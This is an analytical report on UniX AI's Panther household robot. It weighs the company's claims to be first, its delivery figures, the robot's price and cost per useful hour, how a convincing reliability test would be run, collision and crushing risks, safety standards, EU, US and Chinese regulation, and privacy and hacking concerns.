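| 99.9% | 96% | 99.2% | 99.996% |

A robot that notices its mistakes can therefore do well even if its hands are fairly unreliable, but more retries don't make up for poor detection. If each step is 95% reliable and the robot can retry after 80% of failures, even unlimited retries would raise the 62% only to 66%, because it would still miss or be unable to repair the other failures.

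Retries would probably help less in practice than they do in the table. Some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone. Others may happen again, because sunlight that hides a cupboard handle from the cameras on the first try may still hide it on the second. Checking each step also takes time, which is one reason a dependable robot can still be too slow to be useful.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because failures tend to cluster. If a robot never failed in half of all homes and got each step right only 90% of the time in the other half, its average would be 95%. With no retries, it would finish about 51% of 40-step jobs overall, instead of the 13% given by the formula. It would finish every job in the first group of homes but only about one in 68 in the second, so a company should publish results for each home as well as an average.

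### What would make a convincing test

An outside organization should choose the homes, and UniX AI's engineers should not record demonstrations in them beforehand. If the company considers a setup visit a normal part of the service, the testers could allow one but should publish how many hours it took. The homes should include difficult ones with pets, thick rugs, narrow kitchens and poor light.

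The testers should also write down specific chores before the robot arrives, such as putting every dish in the sink and wiping the worktop within 30 minutes, without breaking anything. "Clean the kitchen" is too vague, because the company could later decide what counts as clean.

Every attempt has to count, including those that people abandon. The formula used for GigaAI's trials also applies to repeated runs. If a robot completes 30 randomly chosen runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, with 95% confidence.

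For a robot that makes breakfast every day, that could mean three failed breakfasts a month. A single failure in the 30 runs would raise the limit to about 15%, so leaving out one failed run would make the robot look much more reliable than it had been shown to be. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a failure.

The testers would need to record every intervention, what it was for and how long it lasted. They would need to include extra voice prompts and minor help, such as moving a chair out of the way, as well as major help, such as steering the arms by remote control. These records would also show whether the robot saves work. If each robot needed two minutes of remote help an hour, one operator could look after at most 30 robots, and only if no two needed help at the same time. At 20 minutes an hour, the limit would be three.

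Remote steering is hard to spot from inside the room. The simplest test would be to disconnect the robot from all networks while an observer checks that nobody nearby has a controller. Panther's onboard computer may be powerful enough to run the robot offline. If some of its software runs on distant servers, the testers could leave the connection on and watch the company's control room instead. Network traffic alone wouldn't show whether a person was steering, since the robot could be sending video to a person or to a computer.

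The test should last for weeks, because conditions change. Somebody buys a different kettle or leaves a school bag in the hall, and the robot's grippers get greasy. Twenty homes with five chores a day for four weeks would give 2,800 attempts. That is enough to measure reliability in those homes, but repeating chores in one home gives little evidence about how the robot would do in another. Even if the robot learned to do a chore in all 20 homes, it could be unable to do it in up to 14% of similar homes.

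The 2026 Games had a household event that could serve as a starting point. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Make Beds, Move Luggage in China’s Latest Work Test* (2026) describes a 300-point contest, with 125 points for laundry, 100 for bedroom work and 75 for tidying the living room. During the chores, the robot had to bring in a parcel on a voice command, then resume its task. UniX AI says Panther can handle such interruptions, so the event would have been a good chance to show it. eWeek does not say whether Panther took part.

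## Whether Panther was first, how many were delivered and what it costs

UniX AI's April releases contain at least seven versions of its claim to be first, and an earlier robot that disproves one version may not disprove the others.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | UniX AI, headline | "first service humanoid robot to enter real household deployment" |
| 8 April | UniX AI, body | "one of the first humanoid robots to move toward real household deployment" |
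| 12 April | UniX AI, headline | "First Real-World Home Deployment of Mass-Produced Humanoid Robot" |
| 12 April | UniX AI, body | "first mass-producible, commercially viable service humanoid robot deployed in real households" |
| 12 April | UniX AI, list of strengths | "First real household validation globally" |
| 12 April | UniX AI, on Panther's fame in China | "first humanoid robot deployed in real homes globally" |
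| mid-April | IPS News, headline | "First Commercial Humanoid Robot for Real Homes" |

The sixth claim is the boldest because it isn't limited to commercial or mass-produced robots. UniX AI put it in quotation marks and attributed it to people in China, so the company spread the claim without directly making it.

With enough adjectives, almost any maker can be first. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that 1X calls NEO the "world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot". On 30 June 2026, UBTech launched a household robot called the U1 as the first full-size mass-produced "ultra-bionic" humanoid (UBTech, 2026). Its headline said "mass-produced" but the text below said "designed for mass production", the same slip UniX AI made in April. All these claims could be true at once, because each extra adjective excludes some rivals.

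### Humanoid, mass-produced, deployed, real home

Panther has wheels instead of legs, so UniX AI's claim that it was the first humanoid in real homes depends on a definition of "humanoid" that includes wheeled robots. That definition also covers earlier robots, such as the two-armed wheeled ones that Physical Intelligence had tested in three real homes by 2025.

UniX AI could fairly reply that Physical Intelligence was doing research and had no household robot to sell. That would support the versions of the claim that include the word "commercial", but not "first real household validation globally", because the researchers did test a robot in a home.

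"Mass-produced" describes Panther's arms better than it describes the whole robot. In February, Gasgoo called the eight-joint arms "mass-producible", and by 8 April UniX AI was calling them mass-produced. That may well be true, because Wanda 2.0 has the same kind of arm, and if UniX AI delivers over 100 Wandas a month, it makes over 200 of these arms a month. But Panther also has a new lift and a different set of joints, so making the arms in volume doesn't necessarily mean UniX AI has built many complete Panthers.

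In its own list of strengths, UniX AI uses "validation", a weaker word than "deployed". On 1 April, a week before UniX AI announced deliveries, Ticong wrote that testing was under way in homes and service environments.

That the homes were real is the least doubtful part of the claim. UniX AI doesn't say who lived in them. They could have been employees' homes, but those would still be real homes.

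But if employees' homes count for UniX AI, they must count for its rivals too. On 30 April, 1X's founder wrote in *NEO Factory* (2026) that the company was "expanding our internal home testing program" and that more employees needed NEOs. 1X gave no starting date, but the programme was already running by then, and quite possibly began before UniX AI finished its tests on 31 March.

### How many robots UniX AI makes

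In its 12 April release, UniX AI said the more than 100 robots it was delivering each month were Wanda 2.0s. These deliveries show that the company can build and ship robots, but none of them was a Panther. UniX AI has not said when it expects to reach its target of 1,000 a month.

UBTech's sales offer a rough check on the rate. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) reports that UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and ranked first in the world. If UniX AI had delivered more than 100 robots every month that year, it would have delivered over 1,200, more than UBTech sold.

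The most likely explanation is that "since 2025" means since some point after January. Nine months at 100 a month would be 900 robots, well below UBTech's total. The two companies may also count differently. UBTech includes only robots taller than 160 cm that are neither toys nor remote-controlled, which would exclude Panther if it is exactly 160 cm tall, as Live Science reports. One of the companies may also be exaggerating. These possibilities don't make 100 a month implausible, but they are a reason not to multiply it by twelve to get a yearly total.

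The rate also looks less impressive given how fast the industry is growing. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports that the data firm GGII counted 14,400 humanoids shipped in China in 2025 and expects output to pass 100,000 in 2026. A maker that sold 1,200 robots in 2025 would have had about 8% of the Chinese total. To keep that share if output reached 100,000, it would need to deliver nearly 700 a month.

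A target of 1,000 a month is ambitious but not absurd. Ticong mentions a Chinese factory, linked to the robot maker Leju, that can reportedly finish a robot every half hour. Running day and night, it would produce about 1,440 in a 30-day month.

UniX AI's order book is a bigger difficulty. In April it was worth hundreds of millions of yuan. For comparison, Lucia (2026) reports in *China's Humanoid Robot Boom, Part II* that Zerith, a start-up in Hefei, charges 199,000 yuan for its wheeled H1 robot. At that price, 1,000 robots a month would bring in 199 million yuan, so UniX AI would fill its orders in one to five months. If its robots cost more, the orders would run out sooner. UniX AI would need a steady flow of new customers to justify the higher rate, and these could include households.

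UniX AI repeats the Wanda rate in release after release, yet it hasn't said how many Panthers it has built or delivered. This suggests that the number was small, at least in April. But a private company may have other reasons for not publishing the figure, and a launch only days old would have few deliveries to report.

### What rivals had delivered

Several other companies want to put humanoids in homes. The table compares the four robots with the most information about orders or home use.

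| Robot | Use in homes | Intended users | Numbers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniX AI Panther | Tests in Suzhou finished 31 March 2026; deliveries announced 8 April, destinations unknown | Businesses and wealthy households | Not published | $115,000 (unverified) |
| 1X NEO | Tests with staff by April 2026; still "upcoming" on 3 November | Private customers, first in the US | 10,000 booked in five days | $20,000, or $499 a month |
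| GigaAI SeeLight S1 | Staff homes from about June 2026, with public trials to follow | Trial families, then shoppers | 100 trial robots; about 100 orders | Free during the trial |
| UBTech U1 | First shipments planned for 16 September 2026 | Mainly people who want a companion | 11,000 to 13,361 orders claimed | $17,600 to $145,000 |

1X is UniX AI's closest rival in the claim to be first in homes. It opened orders on 28 October 2025 and says customers booked a full year's production within five days. Those bookings would be worth $200 million if they all became sales at $20,000. Børnich promised in April that the first customers would get their robots in 2026 and that others would wait longer. 1X was giving robots from the production line to its own team first.

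heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* likewise describes private deliveries as a plan for the end of the year. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming". The article is about employees who use a NEO head, rejected as a factory defect, to control a television. 1X had therefore probably not delivered to customers by early November. Whether it did so in the following month is unclear.

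UBTech's U1 is a different sort of product. UBTech advertises the robot's expressions, memory and ability to recognize emotions, and mentions "premium domestic service" only near the end of a long list of uses. The company calls the cheapest version, the Lite, a "semi-torso edition", so the starting price isn't for a whole robot.

The U1's order figures need caution too. TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026) quotes UBTech's founder as saying that the robot had more than 11,000 orders, while the company's release gives 13,361 by the day of the launch. Humanoid.guide's *UBTECH unveils UWORLD U1 humanoids with claimed 13,361 orders* points out that UBTech doesn't say how many customers had paid. The U1 doesn't undermine UniX AI's claim to be first, because its planned shipping date was five months after UniX AI announced its deliveries.

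Three other companies could matter more to UniX AI's claim to be first. Rock-Torcivia listed the US firms Figure AI and Weave among those with robots that can do household chores. She reported in April that the public could not get Figure's newest humanoid, the Figure 03, but did not say the same of Weave's robots. AFP reported that X Square Robot sends robots into homes in China. If Weave or X Square had a robot working in a customer's home before April 2026, UniX AI's claim would depend on the word "humanoid" or "mass-producible".

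### When the claim holds

Whether Panther was first depends on which achievement UniX AI means.

| Possible meaning | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| First two-armed robot to do chores in a real home | Fails | Physical Intelligence's robots did this earlier |
| First legged humanoid in a home | Fails | Panther has wheels |
| First humanoid designed for volume production to work in a home | Cannot be checked | 1X may have started its home tests earlier |
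| First humanoid already made in volume to work in a home | Cannot be checked | UniX AI gives no production figure for Panther |
| First humanoid that a household bought and received | Cannot be checked | UniX AI names no such household |
| One of the first humanoids to move towards household use | Holds, if the Suzhou tests took place as described | Few makers had got this far by April 2026 |

Many readers would take "deployed in real households" in the fifth sense, and UniX AI could have a good case for being first in that sense. If a family had bought a Panther and received it in April, UniX AI would have beaten 1X by at least six months. UniX AI could prove this with a delivery date and one customer willing to confirm it.

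The company has apparently produced neither in the eight months since. Wealthy buyers may prefer to stay out of a robot company's publicity, so this doesn't show that there were no buyers. But UniX AI filmed Panther cleaning a toilet in somebody's home, and a satisfied owner would have been better publicity.

The evidence supports only the modest claim in the body of the 8 April release. News outlets were least likely to repeat that version, because being one of the first to move towards something makes a weak headline.

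### Panther's price

Live Science found no price on UniX AI's website. The only figure is in the Humanoid.guide directory, which lists Panther at $115,000 and marks the entry "Not Verified". The entry also describes Panther as a warehouse and factory robot in pilot use, so the price may be for business customers or may be an estimate.

The figure is possible but high for a machine on wheels, judging by other robots. UBTech's full-size humanoids brought in 820 million yuan in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission. Spread over 1,079 robots, that is about 760,000 yuan (roughly $109,000) each. However, UBTech sells mainly to industry, and the revenue may include installation or software.

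Zerith's H1 is a closer comparison because it has wheels and handles varied objects in shops. At 199,000 yuan, or $29,000, it costs a quarter of Panther's listed price. Lucia reports that Zerith began shipping it abroad in the second quarter of 2026, the same quarter UniX AI announced its Panther deliveries. Panther may have better arms or a stronger computer, but hardware alone seems unlikely to explain the other $86,000. Low production volumes, setup visits and support might explain some of it.

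A high price would at least fit the company's plan to sell to wealthy households abroad. These buyers can afford an early product, but they can also afford a housekeeper who already knows how to do chores such as laundry.

### Cost per useful hour

A household robot is worth its price only if it does work that somebody would otherwise have to do. An hour counts as useful here if the robot spends it on such work and finishes the job. Charging, waiting for instructions and repeated attempts at the same task don't count. Panther's claimed 8 to 16 hours of battery life is therefore an upper limit on its useful time, which is probably much shorter.

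If each robot lasts five years and works every day, dividing its price by the total hours worked gives the following hourly costs, excluding repairs, electricity and human help.

| Robot and price | 1 useful hour a day | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panther at $115,000 | $63 | $32 | $16 |
| Zerith H1 at $29,000 | $16 | $8 | $4 |
| NEO at $20,000 | $11 | $5 | $3 |
| NEO at $499 a month | $16 | $8 | $4 |

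Merritt reports that renting NEO requires a six-month commitment, so a family could try it for $2,994 and then return it. Renting costs more than buying after about 40 months. An hour of NEO's work is also not quite equivalent to an hour of Panther's. 1X won't let NEO handle anything hot or sharp, so a family that mainly wants a robot to cook would get few useful hours from it.

A human cleaner is a more demanding comparison. At an assumed $25 an hour, $115,000 pays for 4,600 hours of cleaning, or about two and a half hours every day for five years. Panther would have to do at least that much work to break even, which would take it five hours a day if it worked at half a person's speed. Where a cleaner costs $6 an hour, the same money pays for ten and a half hours a day, and a half-speed robot would need 21 hours a day to match that. The robot therefore makes most sense in countries with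 high wages, which may be partly why UniX AI is looking abroad.

Repairs and supervision raise the cost further. For a robot with price *P*, a life of *L* years and yearly upkeep *M*, the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour is

(*P*/*L* + *M*)/(365*he*) + *sw*/*e*

Here *h* is the hours the robot works each day and *e* is its speed compared with a person's. The second term covers human help, where *s* is the hours of help needed per hour of robot work and *w* is the helper's hourly pay.

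The following estimates assume that yearly upkeep costs a tenth of the purchase price, that the robot works at half a person's speed, and that it needs six minutes of help an hour from somebody paid $20 an hour. Working four hours a day, Panther would cost about $51 for each hour of a cleaner's work it replaced, more than three times the $16 in the table. Working one hour a day, it would cost $193. NEO would cost about $12 at four hours a day and $37 at one.

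Most of Panther's $51 cost per hour of a cleaner's work replaced comes from its purchase price and slow work. Human help adds only $4, so making the robot fully autonomous would save a buyer less than doubling its speed, which would cut the total to about $26. This is a little surprising, because much of the debate about household robots concerns remote operators. The result depends on the help staying brief. At 30 minutes an hour, help would cost $20. Owners who do the supervising themselves spend time instead of money, and may reasonably doubt that the robot was worth buying.

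A robot can, however, tidy the kitchen at midnight or do ten minutes of work six times a day, whereas a cleaner usually comes for a few hours at once. For somebody who cannot bend down or grip a pan, this availability could be worth much more than the robot's hours of housework suggest, provided Panther is reliable enough to depend on.

### Falling prices and demand in China

The five-year calculation also assumes that a buyer wouldn't do better to wait for a lower price. Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, China Daily reports. If Panther's price fell at the same rate, a robot that cost $115,000 would sell for about $32,000 two years later.

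That is probably too steep, because an average also falls when a company adds smaller, cheaper models. Leju's Kuavo series may be a better guide. Its average price fell by nearly 26% in 2025, to 308,100 yuan. At that rate, Panther would cost about $63,000 after two years, so an early buyer would still pay about $52,000 more than someone who waited.

Guo Tao, a researcher quoted by China Daily, gives two main reasons for the decline. Makers can spread the cost of research and production lines over more robots, and Chinese suppliers have become much better at making key parts such as gears and motor systems. Both should help UniX AI, but the first will help it less than it helps larger rivals unless its output rises well above 100 robots a month.

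The cheapest humanoids do not yet compete with Panther. Noetix sells its Bumi for 9,998 yuan, and Unitree's R1 starts at 26,900 yuan, just under $4,000. These prices show how cheap motors and joints have become, but not that the robots can clean a bathroom. Most Chinese humanoids were still "performative rather than functional", according to the headline of *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026).

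Astribot's T1 may matter more to UniX AI because it is much cheaper. China Daily describes it as an industrial humanoid with a starting price of 89,900 yuan, about $13,000. If robots built for work can sell at that price, the difficult part of a household robot will increasingly be its software, and UniX AI will find it hard to charge $115,000 for Panther's hardware.

Chinese families do seem interested in robots, though perhaps not in housekeepers. UBTech claims more than 100 times as many orders for its companion robot as GigaAI has for the SeeLight S1, which does chores. The comparison is unfair, because UBTech took orders on JD.com, one of China's biggest shopping sites, while GigaAI hadn't yet put its robot in shops. UBTech also cites 90 million adults who live alone and 118 million older people whose children have left home. These people might want company, but most of them won't pay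 119,800 yuan for a companion robot.

Other makers are starting with smaller robots. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes the Qiyuan Q1, which is 88 cm tall, weighs 15 kg and is meant for companionship and entertainment. Tian Hua, the head of Qiyuan's parent company, says that personal robots "are not simply industrial robots moved into homes". The Q1's small size should make it more approachable and safer around children and elderly people, but it also means the robot can't reach a kitchen worktop to do chores such as washing up.

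## Whether Panther is safe and private to live with

Panther weighs about 80 kg, more than five times as much as the Q1. It would share rooms with people who may be asleep, crawling or unsteady on their feet, and UniX AI also offers it for elderly care and companionship. Its cameras and microphones go into bedrooms and bathrooms. The company's April releases contain almost nothing about privacy or physical safety around people.

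### How hard Panther could hit someone

The energy of a moving robot is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. The table compares Panther's two reported top speeds with a slow 0.3 m/s. The stopping distances are for a robot that reacts in a tenth of a second, the upper limit that Humanoid.guide estimates, and then brakes at 2 m/s². The forces are averages for a person pinned against a wall, assuming the body and any padding compress by a total of 2 cm or 5 cm and the motors stop pushing on contact.

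| Speed | Energy | Stopping distance | Force over 2 cm | Force over 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.89 m/s | 143 J | 1.08 m | 7,100 N | 2,900 N |
| 1.5 m/s | 90 J | 0.71 m | 4,500 N | 1,800 N |
| 0.3 m/s | 3.6 J | 0.05 m | 180 N | 72 N |

As a rough yardstick, ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 guidance for industrial robots that work beside people, limits the force on a trapped shin to 130 newtons. Panther would meet that limit only at the slow speed and with padding. The guidance is also meant for adult workers, and a toddler's shin is weaker.

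At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, NEO has about 29 J of kinetic energy, and Panther would have 78 J. NEO's low weight is an advantage, but speed matters more, since Panther moving at 0.3 m/s has only an eighth of the energy NEO has at walking pace.

A robot's weight matters most when the person it hits can't move away. If Panther hit a free-standing 12 kg toddler at 1.5 m/s and the two moved on together, the impact would absorb about 12 J, compared with about 10 J for a robot of NEO's weight. If the child were against a wall, the figures would be 90 J and 34 J. A free-standing child could still be badly hurt by falling, or by a robot that keeps driving.

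If a child appeared in a doorway half a metre away, Panther could stop in time only if it was moving at about 1.2 m/s or less, or slower still if the child was running towards it. It would also have to detect the child. Its head cameras may miss a cat beside the wheels, and a laundry basket in its arms could hide much of the floor.

### Arms, lift and hot pans

The arms can trap people even when the base is still. If an arm can hold 6 kg at a reach of 0.9 m, the same shoulder torque could press with about 265 newtons at a point 0.2 m from the shoulder. That could injure fingers caught between the upper arm and a cupboard.

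The lift is another crushing hazard. If the upper body weighs 30 kg, it would press on anything caught beneath it with nearly 300 newtons, even with the motor off. If the mechanism broke and let it fall the full 80 cm, it would gain 235 J of kinetic energy, more than the whole robot has at top speed. A brake or a screw drive that locks without power would prevent such a fall, and Panther may well have one, though UniX AI doesn't mention one in its releases.

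An older person who stumbles may grab Panther for support, but it is a poor thing to hold on to. With the half-width of 0.25 m assumed earlier, a steady sideways pull of about 160 newtons at a height of 1.2 m would start to tip it, which is roughly the force needed to lift a 17 kg suitcase.

Cooking brings dangers that low speed does little to reduce. If the robot drops a pan of hot oil, the oil can burn someone even if the robot was moving slowly, and a knife needs little force to cut. 1X avoids the problem by keeping NEO away from hot and sharp objects. UniX AI advertises Panther making breakfast, and would have to give that up to do the same.

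### Force limits, covers and emergency stops

A robot with a force limit measures or estimates how hard it is pushing and stops or gives way above a set value. A speed limit reduces the robot's energy before any contact. Soft covers spread a blow over a larger area and a longer distance, which is why the forces in the last column of the table are lower.

An emergency stop lets a person override the software, but the safe way to stop depends on the machine. Cutting all power at once is usually safe for a robot vacuum cleaner. *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, a white paper from Synapticon, which sells robot controls, calls this insufficient for two-legged robots. Panther's wheels make stopping much easier, but its arms still need brakes, because an arm that goes limp while holding a pan will spill what's in it.

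| Protection | What is public about Panther |
|---|---|
| Force limit | "Force control" for handling soft and fragile objects, in the release carried by IPS News; nothing about contact with people |
| Speed limit near people | Nothing from UniX AI |
| Soft cover | Humanoid.guide lists an aluminium frame with a composite shell |
| Emergency stop | Nothing in UniX AI's April releases |

Panther could have all four, since press releases don't usually describe features such as an emergency stop. But other makers do publish such details. LimX Dynamics, a rival, lists a handheld emergency stop in its humanoid's specification. Unitree tells users to keep people a "sufficient safe distance" from its legged humanoid, which would be hard to do in a kitchen. Humanoid.guide lists Panther as safe with humans but cites no test.

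### Standards for household robots

An 80 kg robot poses a risk to children and elderly people, as BriefGlance says. But general product law applies to consumer humanoids, and an international standard has covered household service robots for more than a decade, so BriefGlance exaggerates when it calls comprehensive regulations for consumer humanoids "nonexistent".

That standard is ISO 13482, and the edition still current in June 2026 was *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers "mobile servant robots", a fair description of Panther. It also states that no exhaustive, internationally recognized data on pain and injury limits for collisions existed when it was published. A maker has to assess the risks of its own robot and justify the limits it sets.

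The planned replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The version ISO circulated for comment in 2024 has separate clauses on collisions, instability while carrying loads, stopping, speed control, force control and the robot's autonomous decisions. It also has a new clause on cyber security and data privacy. According to the draft, some of the measurements taken from industrial safety may not suit elderly people and children.

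The new edition may protect pets less. The 2014 scope includes domestic animals where appropriate, whereas the 2024 draft is "limited primarily to human safety". The draft also excludes robots made before the new edition is published, so it won't apply to the first Panthers if that wording is kept.

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the revision lacks limits, test methods and enforcement that could deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues that this is a problem. The complaint about tests is too broad if taken literally, because the 2024 draft includes an annex with an example of how to evaluate braking distance. But the example doesn't set a pass mark, so two makers could follow the same standard and choose quite different speeds for driving past a baby.

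Engineers also have to combine rules written for other machines. In its guide to humanoid safety, the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2025) lists standards for general machinery, industrial robots, service robots and driverless trucks, but none specific to humanoids. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) treats the risks unique to humanoids separately.

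A more specific international safety standard for household robots, IEC 63682, is being drafted. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is the German draft, and was open to objections until 15 July. A separate standard, IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025), covers performance tests rather than safety. It applies to wheeled robots up to 1.75 m tall and 70 cm wide, with a maximum speed of 1.5 m/s. Panther might just fall within these limits, but not if its top speed is really 1.89 m/s.

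### What the law requires in Europe, the United States and China

ISO standards are voluntary, but European Union law requires the maker of a machine like Panther to assess its risks, keep technical records and attach a CE mark, the maker's declaration that the product meets EU rules. Following an officially recognized standard is the easiest way to show compliance.

The Machinery Regulation replaces the current EU law, the Machinery Directive, on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, says countries can't block machines placed on the market before that date under the directive. Which law applies depends on when the individual robot reaches the EU market, so a Panther that arrives in February 2027 comes under the regulation even if others arrived under the directive in December 2026.

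According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements concern AI that performs a safety function, so it will matter whether a neural network or a simpler sensor circuit decides when Panther must stop for a child. For AI embedded in products generally, the AI Act's high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

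The Cyber Resilience Act adds security duties in two stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and any security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission says the national response team that receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

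The full product rules apply from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The reporting duty applies to products of any age, even after the maker stops supporting them. So if UniX AI sells a Panther in Europe now, it must report attacks on the robot, but this act doesn't yet require it to make the robot secure. EU rules for radio equipment partly fill this gap. Since August 2025, they have required internet-connected devices, which should include a robot with Wi-Fi and 5G, to protect networks and personal data.

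The Chinese company AiMOGA Robotics says it has already met several of these requirements. In a 2025 press release, *World's First*, it announced that the testing firm TÜV Rheinland had certified its humanoid Mornine for machinery safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity under EU rules. No such certificate is known for Panther. It may still be legal to sell, because makers can declare many products compliant themselves. A European buyer can ask UniX AI for the declaration of conformity, which must name the laws the robot meets.

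In the United States, most consumer products can go on sale without government approval. A maker, importer or seller that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. These rules give buyers some protection after something goes wrong, but they provide little evidence of whether a new robot with few owners is safe.

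Chinese robots also face political risk in the United States. Knutsson's article on Panther for Fox News linked to another story headlined "US targets Chinese robots over security fears". An American buyer should check the import rules before paying, and ask what would happen to spare parts and software updates if a restriction came later. UniX AI names the Middle East as a market but doesn't say which countries, so Panther can't be checked against any particular law there.

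China published a national framework for humanoid robot standards in early 2026, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The framework mainly sets out which standards the country needs. Makers can't test a robot against it, so it is little help in judging whether Panther is safe.

### What Panther can see and hear

Panther's cameras can record faces, letters, medicine labels and computer screens. The depth camera measures the shape of rooms and of the people in them. Lidar, if fitted, can map the whole floor and show when somebody moves about, although it doesn't record faces. The six microphones can pick up the voices of visitors and children who haven't agreed to be recorded.

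Much of this information could stay inside the robot. Humanoid.guide states that Panther handles perception and movement on board without relying heavily on distant servers, and its powerful computer makes that plausible. But the robot could still send video elsewhere. High-definition video compressed to 5 megabits a second comes to about 18 gigabytes in eight hours, which an ordinary fibre connection can upload easily. Humanoid.guide also lists 5G, so if the robot has a working SIM card, switching off the home's Wi-Fi won't take it offline.

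UniX AI has a strong reason to want the recordings. In its 8 April release, it described a "data-product-market" business model, which fits Yang's deployment-first plan. Joint positions without camera images would be much less useful for imitation learning. The company could reduce the intrusion by uploading only failed attempts, or by blurring faces first. It doesn't say in its April releases whether household Panthers send anything back.

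No privacy policy for Panther has turned up either. UniX AI's rivals publish policies for some of their products. AgiBot's *AimMaster Privacy Policy* names the company responsible for personal data in each market, and UBTECH's *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy* (2026) has sections on sharing, international transfers and children. A policy doesn't prove a company behaves well, but without one a family has little to hold the company to. European data protection law would require UniX AI to tell people what personal data it collects and why.

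### Remote operators and hackers

*Privacy in the age of robotics*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), points out that people may not know whether they are dealing with a robot's own software or a remote human operator. This matters more in a home than in a hotel lobby, because someone who is comfortable getting dressed in front of a machine may feel differently if a stranger is controlling it through a headset.

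1X's safeguards for its expert sessions are sensible but leave gaps. Blurring faces doesn't disguise voices or hide a bank statement on the table. The owner's approval doesn't amount to consent from guests. A no-go zone depends on the robot tracking its location correctly, so a shut door is safer if the robot can't open it.

UniX AI does not appear to have said publicly whether its staff can connect to a Panther in someone's home, or whether the owner would know if they did. Even if the company uses no remote operators, its engineers would probably need some access to diagnose faults and install updates.

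Hackers could use the same connections. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a serious flaw in several Unitree robots, including two humanoids. The flaw was in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect a new robot to their Wi-Fi. An attacker within range could take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. The researchers said they went public after Unitree stopped answering them. Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to owners.

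Nothing links that flaw to Panther, but it shows that a large and experienced maker can get a basic part of setup wrong, and UniX AI is a younger company. A hacked robot is also worse than a hacked security camera, because an intruder could move its arms as well as watch.

An owner could reduce the risk by keeping Panther offline except for updates, if the robot can work offline. But a family that allows no recordings or remote access may have to wait for an engineer to visit when the robot fails.
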